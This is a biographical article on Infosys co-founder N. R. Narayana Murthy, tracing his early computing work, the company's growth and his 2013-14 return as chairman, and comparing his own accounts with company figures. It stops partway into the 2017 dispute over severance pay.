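# N. R. Narayana Murthy: Engineer, Founder of Infosys and Public Voice of Indian Technology

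## Education and early systems work, 1946–1981

N. R. Narayana Murthy (born 20 August 1946) is an Indian engineer who co-founded the software company Infosys in 1981 and was its chief executive until 2002. Infosys was among the firms that made India a large supplier of IT services (writing, adapting and maintaining software for other organisations). Before co-founding Infosys, he spent twelve years as a systems programmer, a researcher, the owner of a failed company and a software manager. Much of what historians know about those years comes from Murthy himself, and his accounts of some events have changed over time.

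### Mysore and Kanpur

Murthy grew up in small towns in southern India, one of eight children of a schoolteacher. He wanted to work in a hydroelectric power station. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of N. R. Narayana Murthy* (2018), he mentions the appeal of both the stations' quiet green valleys and the dams, which were showpieces of Indian development under Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister. He passed the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the elite engineering schools that the government had set up after independence, but did not go. Lodging away from home would have cost about a third of his father's salary, and the government paid his national scholarship only at the end of the year. He stayed in Mysore and took a five-year degree in electrical engineering at the National Institute of Engineering, part of the University of Mysore,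 finishing in 1967.

He entered IIT Kanpur, in northern India, as a graduate student. Nine American universities supported the institute, sending visiting professors and helping it buy equipment. It received a small IBM 1620 computer in 1963 and a much larger IBM 7044 in 1966. The 7044 was among the most powerful computers in India, though it was already nearing obsolescence by American standards, according to the historian Ross Bassett (2009) in *Aligning India in the Cold War Era*. Students could use the computers day and night.

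Murthy began there with control theory, the mathematics of making systems behave as intended. He changed direction after a visiting American computer scientist talked to a group of students over breakfast one Sunday in 1968 about where computing was heading. In *Narayana Murthy at New York University (Stern School of Business)*, a graduation speech, Murthy (2007) recalled going straight from breakfast to the library to read four or five papers the man had suggested. In the museum's interview, Murthy said that the visitor came from Princeton, and that by Monday morning he was asking his adviser to let him switch to computer science.

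V. Rajaraman, who had interviewed Murthy for admission in 1967, became one of his teachers. Rajaraman had trained as an electrical engineer at MIT and Wisconsin and was then building up India's first degree programme in computing. He taught Murthy computer architecture and sat in with the students on a course in automata theory, which deals with abstract machines and what they can compute. After Rajaraman died in November 2025, Murthy wrote in Spark, an IIT Kanpur magazine, that he had learned a good deal just from listening to the questions Rajaraman asked the lecturer. (In December 2026 Murthy gave the first lecture in a series that IIT Gandhinagar named after Rajaraman [IANS, *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job creator*, 2026].) Murthy and a few others would also take over the whole IBM 7044 at night to run simulation programs, which meant mounting tapes on six drives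 at once.

The graduate course in computer science had only twelve students, and each had four or five job offers from companies that used the ageing IBM 1401. J. G. Krishnayya, an MIT-trained professor at the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) in Ahmedabad, came to Kanpur to recruit. He offered a newer kind of computer but about half the pay, ₹800 a month according to the Asia Society's *Mr. Narayana Murthy and Infosys*. Rajaraman told Murthy to take the job because he could study how such a system worked and write software that Indian computer makers needed. Murthy's father told him to do whatever the teacher said. Murthy finished his master's degree in 1969 and went to Ahmedabad as chief systems programmer.

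Bassett thinks that Kanpur mattered to Murthy's later career as much for the people as for the computers, because it brought him into a circle of American-educated Indians who worked with computers and hired one another's students. Murthy's jobs over the next decade support this view. Krishnayya employed him twice, and another MIT graduate gave him his last job before Infosys.

### The time-sharing system at Ahmedabad

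The Ford Foundation paid for the computer at Ahmedabad, a Hewlett-Packard (HP) time-sharing system that many people could use at once from separate terminals. The processor ran one person's program for a fraction of a second, saved its state and turned to the next. Because computers calculate much faster than people type, users hardly noticed one another. On older machines, a programmer typically handed in a stack of punched cards, waited for a printout, corrected the mistakes and queued again. The Ahmedabad system served 16 teletypewriters, which were keyboards with built-in printers, and its users programmed in BASIC, a language for beginners. IIM Ahmedabad describes it as the first time-sharing system in India.

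Accounts differ on the computer's model. Murthy told the museum that it was an HP 2116B. The historian Vedica Kant calls it an HP 2100A in *Source Code*, which draws on her own interviews with him. The index to a third interview, *Joining the Computer Center in IIM Ahmedabad*, from the digital archive itihaasa, lists both, so the centre may have had one after the other. The 2116B is better supported as the original machine, because itihaasa's page *NASSCOM in the Early 2000s* also lists an item on Murthy and a colleague, T. P. Rama Rao, with the institute's "HP 2116B".

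The job was unusual because the centre had the source code of the time-sharing system, the text of the program as HP's engineers had written it. Murthy's group could therefore read how the operating system worked, which most computer users could not. They studied the scheduler, which decides whose program runs next, and the routines that respond to signals from devices such as teletypewriters, and they altered the system to suit the institute. Murthy maintains that HP's code did not contain a single bug. No user could really establish that, but he says the code taught him how one should write a large piece of software.

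The group then used the HP machine to write software for the TDC-312, a minicomputer made by the state-owned Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL) and modelled on the American PDP-8. The HP processor could not run programs written in the TDC-312's instructions, so Murthy's group wrote a simulator, a program that makes one computer behave like another.

A simulator of this kind uses part of the host computer's memory to represent the other machine's memory and its registers, the few storage cells in which a processor does its arithmetic. It fetches one TDC-312 instruction, works out what the real TDC-312 would do, updates the stored copy to match, and goes on to the next instruction. It also has to reproduce the TDC-312's limits. The TDC-312 handled numbers in units of 12 binary digits, which can count from 0 to 4,095, so adding 1 to 4,095 had to give 0, even though the HP computer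 had room for larger numbers. If the simulator does all this correctly, a program that runs on it will also run unchanged on the real TDC-312.

The group built a BASIC interpreter to run on the simulator. An interpreter carries out a program one statement at a time, whereas a compiler first translates the whole program into machine instructions. The HP processor ran the simulator, which in turn carried out the interpreter's TDC-312 instructions. This was slow because each simulated instruction required many real ones, but it let programmers write and test software for a machine they did not have, from any of 16 terminals, in a country where computers were very scarce. Once the interpreter worked, it could in principle run directly on ECIL's hardware.

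Murthy told Kant that he also wrote programs for teaching accounting, production methods and inventory management, as well as management games for the students.

### Paris and the Bulgarian border

Murthy got a job abroad through a research paper he wrote with Krishnayya. It was about deadlock, which happens when two programs each hold something the other needs, such as a tape drive and a printer, and both wait forever. They presented the paper at a conference in Italy, where the session chairman was a director of SESA, a software company in Paris. Krishnayya told the chairman that Murthy, his student, had done the work, and a job offer followed. Murthy already had a scholarship for a doctorate at the Technion in Israel, but he chose Paris, where he joined an 18-member team building an operating system. Kris Swank's encyclopedia entry, *Murthy, N. R. 1946–*, dates the job to 1972–74.

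Murthy had arrived in Paris with the politics of his generation. He admired Nehru's state-led development and remembered that the Soviet Union had helped India build steel plants when the United States refused. He saw that France was prosperous, and he listened to political arguments in the cafés and at the Sorbonne. He came to think that a society escapes poverty only by creating jobs, that entrepreneurs create those jobs, and that the government should make it easy for them to do so.

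In 1974 he set out to hitchhike home. He reached Niš, a Yugoslav town near the Bulgarian border, on a Saturday night with no local money to buy food. On Sunday evening he boarded the Sofia Express and began talking in French with a young woman in his compartment. Her companion fetched the police, apparently because he thought the two were criticising the Bulgarian government. The police took the woman away, dragged Murthy off the train and locked him in a small, cold room at the station. Eventually they put him on a goods train and told him he was free to go because he came from India, a friendly country.

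He has given different accounts of how long he was held. In the 2007 speech he said that the police held him for over 72 hours and that he went 108 hours without eating, including part of the rail journey to Istanbul. In a 2018 interview he put the time in the room at about 120 hours, but he also said it lasted from Sunday night until one o'clock on Wednesday night. That is a little over three days, which is closer to the figure he gave in 2007.

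The detention probably confirmed a view Murthy had mostly reached already, although in the speech he thanks the guards for turning him "from a confused Leftist into a determined, compassionate capitalist". He told the museum that his leftism was already weakening in France, and Kant, who does not mention the detention, writes that Murthy had chosen his side before he left Paris.

Murthy still uses the phrase "compassionate capitalism", which he did not invent. One of the museum's interviewers had first come across it while reading about Jamsetji Tata, the founder of the Tata business group. Murthy explains it as "capitalism in mind and socialism at heart", by which he means that business leaders should restrain themselves. He argues that if they take too large a share of the money and power, poorer people will turn against capitalism, and it will then be unable to abolish poverty, which is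 why he values it. His argument includes no specific limit on that share.

### Pune and Softronics

Back in India, Murthy worked again for Krishnayya, who had started the Systems Research Institute, a think tank in Pune, near Mumbai, that applied mathematical modelling to large public bodies. One study compared the drilling records of the state's Oil and Natural Gas Commission and another company, Oil India, looked for what explained the differences, and advised the government on how the commission could improve. The institute had no computer, so it used one at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai.

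Murthy left to start his first company, Softronics, which Kant dates to 1976. He planned to write application software, such as accounting programs, for Indian corporations, but there were not enough customers. India had 217 computers in 1974, according to a survey Bassett cites, with 65 per cent from IBM and only 11 per cent from ECIL. A firm selling software to Indian users could hope for a couple of hundred installations at best, and many of those belonged to laboratories and government bodies.

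Murthy also blames IBM's departure from India in a dispute over the government's limits on foreign ownership. That can only be part of the explanation, because the market was tiny even with IBM in it. IBM left under the Janata government, which took office in 1977, and by Kant's account Softronics was already in difficulty before then.

Accounts differ on how long Softronics lasted. Murthy says he closed it within eight to nine months, while IIT Kanpur says in its profile of him that it failed after about a year and a half. If Softronics opened in 1976, the shorter period fits more easily with the later dates, since Swank writes that Murthy started his next job in 1977 and Murthy counts about four years there before 1981. He concluded from the failure that the customers were abroad and that he needed to learn how to sell to them.

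### Patni Computer Systems

Murthy went to Patni Computer Systems to learn, joining as head of its software group. Its founder, Narendra Patni, had studied at MIT. The licence regime, India's pre-1991 system of government permits for imports, foreign currency and business expansion, shaped Patni's business. Murthy wrote in Spark that, to protect ECIL, the government kept large Indian corporations from importing powerful computers and made licences for such machines almost impossible to obtain. *History of Computing in India, 1955-2010* (Rajaraman, 2014) treats the whole history of Indian computing as a product of the ruling party's politics and the policies those politics allowed officials to make.

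The regime's one exception allowed a company to import a computer if it promised to export software worth twice the machine's value. The rule was meant to bring in foreign currency, which India was short of. The obligation was heavy, but it gave a small firm access to a modern computer that far bigger companies could not get. A software exporter rarely needed its computer all day, so it could sell the remaining hours to Indian corporations that had no other access to such a machine.

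Murthy credits a committee under Rajaraman with this policy, but the dates do not quite match. Patni was already working under the 200 per cent rule in 1976, while Pramod Bhatt, another of Rajaraman's students, writes in Spark of a software export policy that the two men worked on in 1981. The later policy may have extended an existing rule.

Patni had begun by sending typing work to India. American firms were putting documents such as court judgments into electronic databases, and Indian typists punched the text onto paper tape for shipment to the United States. In 1976 the company reached an agreement with Data General, an American minicomputer maker. Patni bought its machines, became its distributor in India and wrote software for it, and this software counted towards the export obligation. Under Murthy the group exported software, sold Data General computers to Indian customers and wrote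 applications for them. He also oversaw the data centre and built up a staff of about 100.

In 1979 Patni signed a $500,000 contract with Data Basics Corporation, a New York software vendor, for the Comprehensive Apparel Manufacturer's Package (CAMP). Its users, including Reebok and Jockey, made clothes and shoes or imported them from Asia for sale in the United States. Kant writes that Patni was to develop the package, but Murthy remembers that Data Basics had already written it. In his account, his group first upgraded CAMP to run on a larger computer, the Data General MV/8000, and then moved it, with added functions, to an IBM 4341. Such a move takes detailed technical work, because every part of the program that depends on the old machine's operating system, file storage or terminals has to change, while the customer's results must stay the same.

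The contract was one of the largest of its kind in India at the time. Kant regards it as the beginning of the outsourcing industry in its later form because the client, Data Basics, was a software vendor with its own customers. Until then, Indian firms had mostly written software for computer manufacturers, as Patni did for Data General. Now the work done in India went into products that ordinary American businesses used. Murthy says his side developed the software and Data Basics sold it.

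Working at Patni also gave Murthy the American connections he had lacked at Softronics. Kanpur and Ahmedabad had made him a capable systems programmer, but Bassett argues that such skill was not scarce. India had many computing businesses in these decades, and the ones that grew large were those that could get work from the United States. In 1981 Murthy and six Patni colleagues left to found Infosys.

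## Founding Infosys and running it, 1981–2002

Murthy founded Infosys on 7 July 1981 with Nandan Nilekani, S. Gopalakrishnan, S. D. Shibulal, K. Dinesh, N. S. Raghavan and Ashok Arora, all from his software group at Patni. He was six weeks short of 35 and believed he would fail as an entrepreneur if he started any later. His wife, Sudha Murty, an engineer at the vehicle maker TELCO, gave him ₹10,000 from her savings. She recalls in The Week's *Infosys @ 40* that their house in Pune was the first office.

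Infosys started with ₹10,000, which was worth a little over $1,000 in 1981, when a dollar cost between eight and nine rupees. The company gives the sum as $250, and Murthy repeated that figure to the Computer History Museum. Someone probably converted the rupees at a much later rate. In the prospectus for its American share sale, Infosys (1999) converted Murthy's salary at the March 1998 rate of ₹39.53 to the dollar. At that rate, ₹10,000 comes to $253.

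Most of the early money was an advance from Data Basics, which had been Patni's most important client. After its contract with Patni ended, Data Basics signed a six-year contract with Infosys to adapt, install and support its clothing-industry package for customers in the United States, Europe and Japan. According to The Week, Data Basics remained Infosys's only client until 1987. When one of its cheques came late, Infosys could not pay salaries, and Sudha Murty pledged her jewellery to a bank for about ₹20,000.

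In 2000, Murthy told Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school journal, that he had wanted Infosys to be India's first software company owned by its professionals. He said he moved it to Bangalore because his younger colleagues could not have afforded to live anywhere convenient in Mumbai.

### From the client's office to Bangalore

Infosys could not afford to import a computer, so its engineers went to the United States and worked on the client's machines. Saurabh Srivastava, a co-founder of the industry association NASSCOM, described the usual terms to Kant. The Indian firm paid the airfare and an Indian salary of ₹2,000 to ₹3,000 a month, and the client paid the living costs, about $1,000 a month. The firm asked for payment in advance and gave a discount in return. In effect, clients lent the firm working capital, which Indian banks would not lend without physical collateral.

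Critics called this "body shopping", meaning that a firm rents out programmers by the month while the client runs the project and keeps whatever they write. Srivastava accepts that the term became derogatory but says exporters at the time had no alternative. That is hard to dispute for a company with no computer, foreign currency or data link.

Infosys took about two years to get a computer, and most of that time was spent waiting for a licence. When a large minicomputer arrived in 1984, customs officials demanded a bribe. Murthy told the manager handling the import to pay duty at 135 per cent instead and appeal for a refund. Once it had a machine, Infosys could write software in India and post the disks to America. The disks took about two weeks to arrive, and colleagues there installed and supported the software.

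A satellite link removed that delay, but few Indian companies could afford the ground station it needed. Texas Instruments, the American chip maker, set up its own link in 1985 between its Bangalore software centre and its offices abroad. Other firms depended on VSNL, the state company that controlled international lines, which would not tell applicants what a connection would cost or when they would get it. The government's Department of Electronics then created software technology parks, where it pooled demand from many firms and paid VSNL in advance for high-speed links. Companies in the parks could import computers without a licence or duty, and they paid no tax on export profits. Gopalakrishnan dates Infosys's own link to the late 1980s.

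In 1991, when India was running out of foreign currency, the government dismantled much of the licence regime. Infosys could then send people abroad and open foreign offices far more easily, and it could set the price of its own shares. Mishra, in *Off the beaten track*, quotes Murthy as saying that he lost about 11 of his 21 years as chief executive to fighting for licences, and that Infosys could not open offices overseas before the reforms. The claim about offices is too strong, since Kant records two American offices in 1987. When Murthy describes officials as an obstacle, he also leaves out how much the later tax policy helped. In the year to March 1998, Infosys set aside less than 6 per cent of its pre-tax profit for tax.

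### The global delivery model

By the late 1990s Infosys had a standard way of dividing a project between the client's site and India, which it later called the global delivery model. Two to five engineers visited the client and worked out what the software had to do. The project managers then went back to India to supervise the 10 to 50 people who wrote and tested it, while a few colleagues stayed with the client to deal with changes. At the end a team returned to install the system. For maintenance, 10 to 20 engineers went to the client to learn the existing software, and most then looked after it from India. Infosys estimated that it did about 80 per cent of its project work in India, where the average software salary was about 15 per cent of the American average.

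A made-up example shows the effect on costs. Suppose a project needs 100 person-months of work. For each month worked onsite, the supplier charges $8,000 and spends $5,600 on pay, travel and living expenses. For each month worked offshore, it charges $3,000 and spends $1,500.

| Illustrative figures | All 100 months onsite | 20 onsite, 80 offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $800,000 | $400,000 |
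| Supplier's cost | $560,000 | $232,000 |
| Gross profit | $240,000 | $168,000 |
| Gross margin | 30% | 42% |

The client pays half as much. The supplier earns less from this one project, but the 100 onsite months it would otherwise have used are enough for five projects divided this way, which together earn $840,000. This was an advantage because American visas were limited. At the end of 1998 Infosys had 342 people in the United States on work visas, and the government had reached its annual limit for the main type, the H-1B, that May. Infosys reported the same pattern in its accounts, with onsite work bringing in more revenue per person but at a lower margin. Its overall gross margin in the year to March 1998 was 41 per cent.

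The model also carried a risk, because Infosys did many projects for a fixed price and had to pay for the extra months itself if it underestimated the work.

Other companies had used the core of the model before Infosys did, although the museum's interviewer credited Murthy with conceiving it and Infosys claims to have pioneered it. Tata Consultancy Services was writing software in India for the American computer maker Burroughs in the mid-1970s, and Patni was doing so for Data General before Infosys existed. Texas Instruments had engineers in Bangalore working with Dallas by satellite while Infosys was still sending disks by post. In its 1999 prospectus, for which it was legally liable, Infosys claimed only to be "one of the pioneers" of the model, which it dated to the mid-1980s.

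Gopalakrishnan's claim in The Week, that Infosys was the first company to champion the model, is easier to defend. Infosys made it a routine that thousands of new graduates could follow. In 1993 it set up a centre in Bangalore that worked only for Nortel, the Canadian telecommunications company, and by the end of 1998 about 245 people worked there. Infosys also reached the fourth of five levels on a Carnegie Mellon University scale of how well software firms control their work, a level reached by only 2 per cent of the more than 1,000 companies tested. Murthy is better described as the man who organised and sold offshore work on a large scale than as its inventor.

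Infosys also used the model to answer the charge of body shopping. The company stressed that it managed whole projects rather than supplying extra staff for clients to supervise, and in 1998 only about 15 per cent of its software staff were at client sites at any time. Yet Dataquest's *Infosys Technologies Setting Trends* (2000) puts onsite projects at 49 per cent of the company's business in the year to March 2000. Higher prices for onsite work probably explain most of the gap, since in the example above 20 per cent of the work brings in 40 per cent of the fee. The label no longer described most employees' work, but the company still earned a great deal from engineers in clients' offices. Clients also still owned nearly all the software. Infosys's own products, chiefly a banking system, brought in 5.9 per cent of revenue in the year to March 1998.

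### The $1 million offer

In 1987 Infosys formed a joint venture with Kurt Salmon Associates, an Atlanta consulting firm, to win American customers, according to ICMR, a publisher of business case studies. The venture collapsed in 1989. "We had nothing after eight years," Gopalakrishnan told Rediff, while former classmates had cars and houses. Business Standard reports that Arora left that year, when Infosys was close to failing. The break with the American firm may have been less sudden than these accounts suggest. According to Infosys's prospectus, Gopalakrishnan managed projects at the venture until 1994, and the venture continued under another name.

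A large conglomerate then offered the founders $1 million for their shares. Kant dates the decision to January 1990, Gopalakrishnan puts the offer in 1989, and Murthy has given dates from the end of 1989 to 1991. Most of his colleagues were willing to sell. In his 2007 speech, Murthy said that he listened to them for about four hours, then offered to buy them all out although he had no money, and that they agreed to stay after another hour. But he told Knowledge at Wharton that they changed their minds within minutes. In the version he gave Mishra, he told them only that he would carry on and that anyone who wanted to could leave.

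He seems to have relied little on forecasts. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the founders had thousands of reasons for pessimism and were optimistic only because they wanted to be. They had some reason for hope because General Electric (GE) had begun sending work to India after its chief executive, Jack Welch, visited in 1989. But no one at the meeting could have counted on the reforms of 1991, and without them the refusal might look very different. In March 1999 the shares listed under Murthy's name were worth about $188 million.

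### General Electric and the limits on dependence

Kant names GE as a main source of Infosys's growth from 1989 to 1994. By 1995 one customer supplied a quarter of Infosys's revenue, and that summer the customer called its Indian suppliers to a Bangalore hotel to negotiate prices. In Murthy's account, the customer put each supplier in a separate room and used the best terms from each to bargain with the others. Late on the last day, Murthy refused the customer's price. He said that at that price Infosys could not pay for good people and training and would end up letting the customer down, and he promised an orderly handover to another supplier.

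The customer that Murthy called only a "Fortune-10 corporation" in the 2007 speech was almost certainly GE. Seven years earlier, he told Knowledge at Wharton that Infosys had lost GE's business, which made up 25 to 27 per cent of its revenue. He dated the loss to 1990, but it happened in 1995. He recalled explaining it to shareholders and analysts, and Infosys had no public shareholders until 1993. Infosys also wrote in its prospectus that in 1995 it sharply reduced its work for its largest client rather than accept lower prices and commit more staff.

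Murthy also said in the speech that Infosys's revenue was about $5 million at the time, but the company reported $18.1 million for the year to March 1995. A quarter of that is $4.5 million, so he may have been remembering what GE paid.

Infosys then set up a Risk Mitigation Council to keep it from depending too heavily on any one client, technology, country, type of application or employee. The largest client's share of revenue fell to 15.6 per cent in the year to March 1997 and 10.5 per cent the year after. By 2000 the company had capped any one client's share at 10 per cent, and its largest client supplied 7 per cent, according to Dataquest. It made much less progress in reducing its dependence on one country, as the United States still accounted for 78 per cent of exports that year.

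The refusal hurt Infosys less than Murthy had feared. Revenue rose by 47 per cent in the year to March 1996, the year it gave up the work. American companies wanted more programmers than they could hire, so Infosys could find other customers for the staff this freed. In a weaker market, the same decision could have forced it to lay them off.

### Selling shares and giving them to staff

Before the reforms, a government official called the Controller of Capital Issues set the price at which a company could first sell shares to the public. Kant quotes Murthy telling a Yale University interviewer in 2006 that the official rarely allowed more than the par value, the nominal amount printed on the share. Infosys shares had a par value of ₹10, but by 1993 the control was gone and the company offered them at ₹95. At ₹10, it would have had to sell more than nine times as many shares to raise the same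 money, and the founders would have given up far more of the company.

Even so, investors did not buy all the shares on offer. Most had never heard of software, and the friends and relatives Murthy approached asked for guarantees and then bought nothing. The American bank Morgan Stanley rescued the sale by taking a stake usually put at 13 per cent. Infosys raised about $4.4 million and spent much of it on its Bangalore campus. In 1994 it sold another $7.7 million of shares privately to foreign institutions.

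In 1994 Infosys also became one of the first Indian companies to give employees stock options. A trust held the shares, and a board of three directors and two outsiders chose which employees could buy them, at ₹100 each. Employees could not sell the shares for five years, and those who resigned or were dismissed lost them. The founders could not take part. The company later issued free extra shares twice, so an employee who had bought one share before October 1997 held four by March 1999, together worth ₹12,640.

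By early 2000, Murthy counted 219 dollar millionaires and about 2,000 rupee millionaires among the staff, and he thought his driver was worth about ₹10 million. But the plan covered at most about 9 per cent of the company, while directors and executives, mostly the founders, held nearly 32 per cent. It also had a cost for other shareholders. Indian accounting rules let Infosys leave that cost out of its profits, but American rules required the company to count it. Infosys expected a charge of $13.7 million under the American rules for the first three months of 1999, large enough that it warned investors of a possible quarterly loss.

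### Year 2000 repairs, Nasdaq and the handover

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could have processed 2000 as 1900. Finding and correcting every date in a large system was slow, routine work with a fixed deadline, which suited large teams in India. This work accounted for 23.3 per cent of Infosys's revenue in the year to March 1998.

This work had a known end date, and Infosys says it accepted such projects only where they might lead to others. Bianco's *Infosys Technologies Ltd* gives the example of the American insurer Aetna, which used about 50 Infosys people on date repairs in 1999 and then ordered 300 more for internet projects. Date repairs fell from 12 per cent of revenue to 1 per cent over the year to March 2000, but total revenue grew by 68 per cent.

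On 11 March 1999 Infosys became the first Indian company to list on Nasdaq. It sold certificates, each representing half a share, for $34 apiece and raised about $70 million. It had no bank debt and $22.8 million in cash, so it did not urgently need the money. The listing made it better known to American clients and let it offer employees options on shares traded in dollars. Murthy also found that American students, whom Infosys was starting to recruit, no longer dismissed it at once.

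The figures below for years up to 1998 come from the prospectus, and the later ones from the annual report that Infosys (2003) filed in the United States.

| Year to March | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.5 |
| 1995 | 18.1 |
| 1996 | 26.6 |
| 1997 | 39.6 |
| 1998 | 68.3 |
| 1999 | 121.0 |
| 2000 | 203.4 |
| 2001 | 413.9 |
| 2002 | 545.1 |

Revenue doubled in the year to March 2001, at the end of the internet boom, and grew by 32 per cent the following year. In March 2002 Murthy handed the job of chief executive to Nilekani, who had been chief operating officer since 1999. Murthy remained chairman. Under the company's rules as they stood in 1999, he could keep that post without re-election for as long as he and his relatives owned at least 5 per cent of the shares.

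## Chairman, retirement, the 2013–14 return and the 2017 dispute

After March 2002 Murthy stayed on as executive chairman and chief mentor, chairing the board and helping to manage the company. Infosys retired its executives at 60, so when he reached that age on 20 August 2006, he gave up his management role but continued to chair the board. He left the board in August 2011, at 65, and received the honorary title of chairman emeritus.

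In these years he became known for his views on corporate governance, the rules by which boards supervise managers and answer to shareholders. In 2002 he led a committee on the subject for the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator. Independent directors held at least half the seats on the Infosys board from 2000, and nine of 15 by late 2011. In 2017 he and the board accused each other of breaching these standards.

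### Four founders in a row

Murthy's first three successors as chief executive were all co-founders. According to NDTV's *The Infosys story*, Nandan Nilekani handed over to S. Gopalakrishnan in 2007, and S. D. Shibulal was chosen in 2011. Revenue grew by about 41 per cent a year in the five years to March 2007 and by about 18 per cent a year in the next four, which included the financial crisis.

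T. V. Mohandas Pai, the head of human resources and the non-founder with the best chance of becoming chief executive, resigned in April 2011 and questioned how the board chose people for the post. Rama Bijapurkar, a former independent director, wondered whether the board had weighed the case for giving every founder a turn against the disadvantages of changing leaders so often. K. Ramachandran, who teaches family business at the Indian School of Business, told Knowledge at Wharton that Murthy should have separated ownership from management. He suspected that Murthy had a soft spot for his "brothers".

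K. V. Kamath, the banker who succeeded Murthy as chairman, replied that the founders were professionals first and founders second, and that the board had chosen on merit. Murthy said that Pai might be Shibulal's equal but Shibulal had served longer, and that the promotion rules Pai had designed gave weight to length of service. That is a fair answer to Pai but a weak one to Ramachandran, because founders will nearly always have served longest and so benefit from such a rule.

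### The recall of June 2013

In the year to March 2013, Infosys' revenue grew by only 5.8 per cent to $7.4 billion, missing its own forecast. The operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 28.8 to 25.8 per cent. Infosys' *Fact Sheet* gives these figures and shows that part of the growth came from Lodestone, a Swiss consulting firm that it bought that year. Without Lodestone, revenue would have grown by about 4 per cent.

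Tata Consultancy Services and Cognizant, two of Infosys's main rivals, did well in the same market, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Infosys forecast growth of 6 to 10 per cent for the following year, while the industry expected 12 to 14 per cent. Infosys was also losing its advantage in margins, which had once been the best in the industry. Officials blamed the company's reliance on banks and on projects that clients could easily postpone. Infosys had started a strategy, Infosys 3.0, to earn more from consulting and its own products, but products and platforms still supplied only 5.7 per cent of revenue, slightly less than the year before.

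On 1 June 2013 the board made Murthy executive chairman for five years, at a salary of ₹1 a year. Reuters' *Under pressure Infosys recalls Murthy as chairman* (2013) cites a run of poor results and a loss of market share. Kamath stepped aside for him and said that shareholders had asked for stronger executive leadership (Infosys, 2013). Shibulal stayed on as chief executive, and Gopalakrishnan, now executive vice chairman, looked after the most important clients. Murthy called the request to return "sudden, unexpected, and most unusual". To allow the appointment, Infosys raised the retirement age for his post from 60 to 75.

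Ramachandran saw the recall as a sign of desperation, because Murthy had had years as chairman to prepare new leaders. Pai objected to founders serving as chief executives but thought Murthy would revive sales.

Murthy also asked for a chairman's office staffed by a team he would choose himself. The team included his son, Rohan Murty, as his executive assistant, also on ₹1 a year. Rohan Murty had a doctorate in computer science from Harvard and researched wireless networks. But Murthy had always insisted that the founders' children should not join the company. Shriram Subramanian, a former employee who had founded the investment adviser InGovern, said the move abandoned the company's professed principles on retirement and relatives. Ramachandran thought Infosys had lost its moral advantage over other Indian firms as a result. Murthy answered that his son was there to make him more effective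 and would not be the next chief executive. Rohan Murty left in June 2014, on the day his father gave up his executive role.

### What changed in a year

Under Murthy, Infosys went back to the methods that had built it. It cut costs by moving work from clients' sites to India. Managers told analysts in April 2014 that the offshore share of the work had risen by 1.8 percentage points in six months, to 70.6 per cent (Infosys, 2014). The company also signed large outsourcing contracts, including one to develop software for Volvo Cars and another to look after all the applications of a big European bank. But large contracts were one of the few areas where prices were not holding steady. Murthy also takes credit for the company's first project to use automation based on machine learning, completed for a European telecommunications customer in March 2014.

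Many senior people left, including Ashok Vemuri, V. Balakrishnan and B. G. Srinivas, the three younger executives whom Infosys had promoted to the board in 2011. All three had resigned by the time Murthy stepped down. In a 2017 address to shareholders, printed in The News Minute's *Whatever I have stood for is in the interest of Infosys*, Murthy said he had provided a "dignified and courteous exit" for people who saw no bright future for themselves in the company's new direction. The departures left Infosys with fewer internal candidates for chief executive.

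In the same address, Murthy said that in his time Infosys had doubled its growth rate and raised its operating margin by two percentage points. The table compares the year before his return with the year that covered most of it. The figures come from the company's fact sheet for 2013 and the annual results that Infosys (2014) published the following April, except staff turnover for the second year, which comes from the analysts' call.

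| | Year to March 2013 | Year to March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, full year | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| Revenue growth, January–March, on a year earlier | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Operating margin, full year | 25.8% | 24.0% |
| Operating margin, January–March | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Staff turnover over 12 months | 16.3% | 18.7% |

Both of Murthy's claims are true, but only because he compared full years for growth and final quarters for the margin. The full-year margin fell. Growth was also fading by the end of the year. In January–March 2014, which Shibulal called a disappointing quarter, revenue was slightly lower than in the previous quarter.

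Lodestone also inflated the growth figure, because Infosys owned it for less than half of the first year but all of the second. If Lodestone kept earning at its early 2013 rate, it supplied about a fifth of the second year's increase. Without it, growth would have been about 4 per cent in the first year and 9 per cent in the second, so the rate still roughly doubled.

A weaker rupee helped raise Infosys's margin. A dollar bought about 54 rupees in March 2013 and about 60 a year later. Infosys earned most of its money abroad and paid most of its staff in rupees, so this change would have helped its margin under any chairman. But moving work offshore also raises the margin, and managers described doing so in the two quarters when it rose. This is probably the best evidence that Murthy's return made a difference.

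One year is too short to judge much more about Murthy's return. Large outsourcing contracts take months to win and then bring in revenue for years, so much of the 2013–14 revenue came from work sold before he returned, and much of what his team sold counted towards his successor's results. Staff turnover is just as hard to attribute to one leader. Infosys gave two rounds of pay rises within nine months, which managers hoped would persuade more people to stay (Infosys, 2014). Turnover still reached an annual rate of 23.4 per cent in April–June 2014, then fell to 13.4 per cent by January–March 2015 (Infosys, 2015). Vishal Sikka was chief executive for most of that fall, but the pay rises came before he took over.

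### Handing over to Vishal Sikka

In June 2014 the board chose Sikka, a computer scientist and former senior executive at the German software company SAP, as the first chief executive who was not a founder. The old leadership left in stages, on dates Infosys (2014) set out in advance. Murthy and Gopalakrishnan gave up their executive posts on 14 June, and Shibulal left on 31 July. Murthy remained non-executive chairman until 10 October. The next day Kamath became chairman again, and Murthy went back to being chairman emeritus.

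Murthy served little more than a year of his five-year term as executive chairman. In 2017 he said he had left as soon as the company met the objectives of his return.

Sikka wanted Infosys to depend less on adding staff and more on software and AI. The company launched an AI platform called Nia, which more than 70 clients were using by 2017. In December 2015, after Murthy had left, OpenAI (2015) named Infosys among the donors backing its launch and Sikka among its advisers.

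Quarterly revenue rose from $2.13 billion to $2.65 billion over Sikka's three years, or about 7.5 per cent a year. That was slower than during the year Murthy was back. The board instead compared Sikka's record with that of competitors, and said he had taken Infosys from well behind the industry into its top quarter.

### Severance, pay and Panaya

Murthy's quarrel with the board began over severance pay for Rajiv Bansal, the chief financial officer, who left in October 2015. Infosys agreed to pay him about ₹17 crore (170 million rupees), according to The Week's *Is turning a blind eye to Murthy the only way ahead*. Murthy said this was ten times what a standard Infosys contract allowed, and he wanted to know who had approved it and why.

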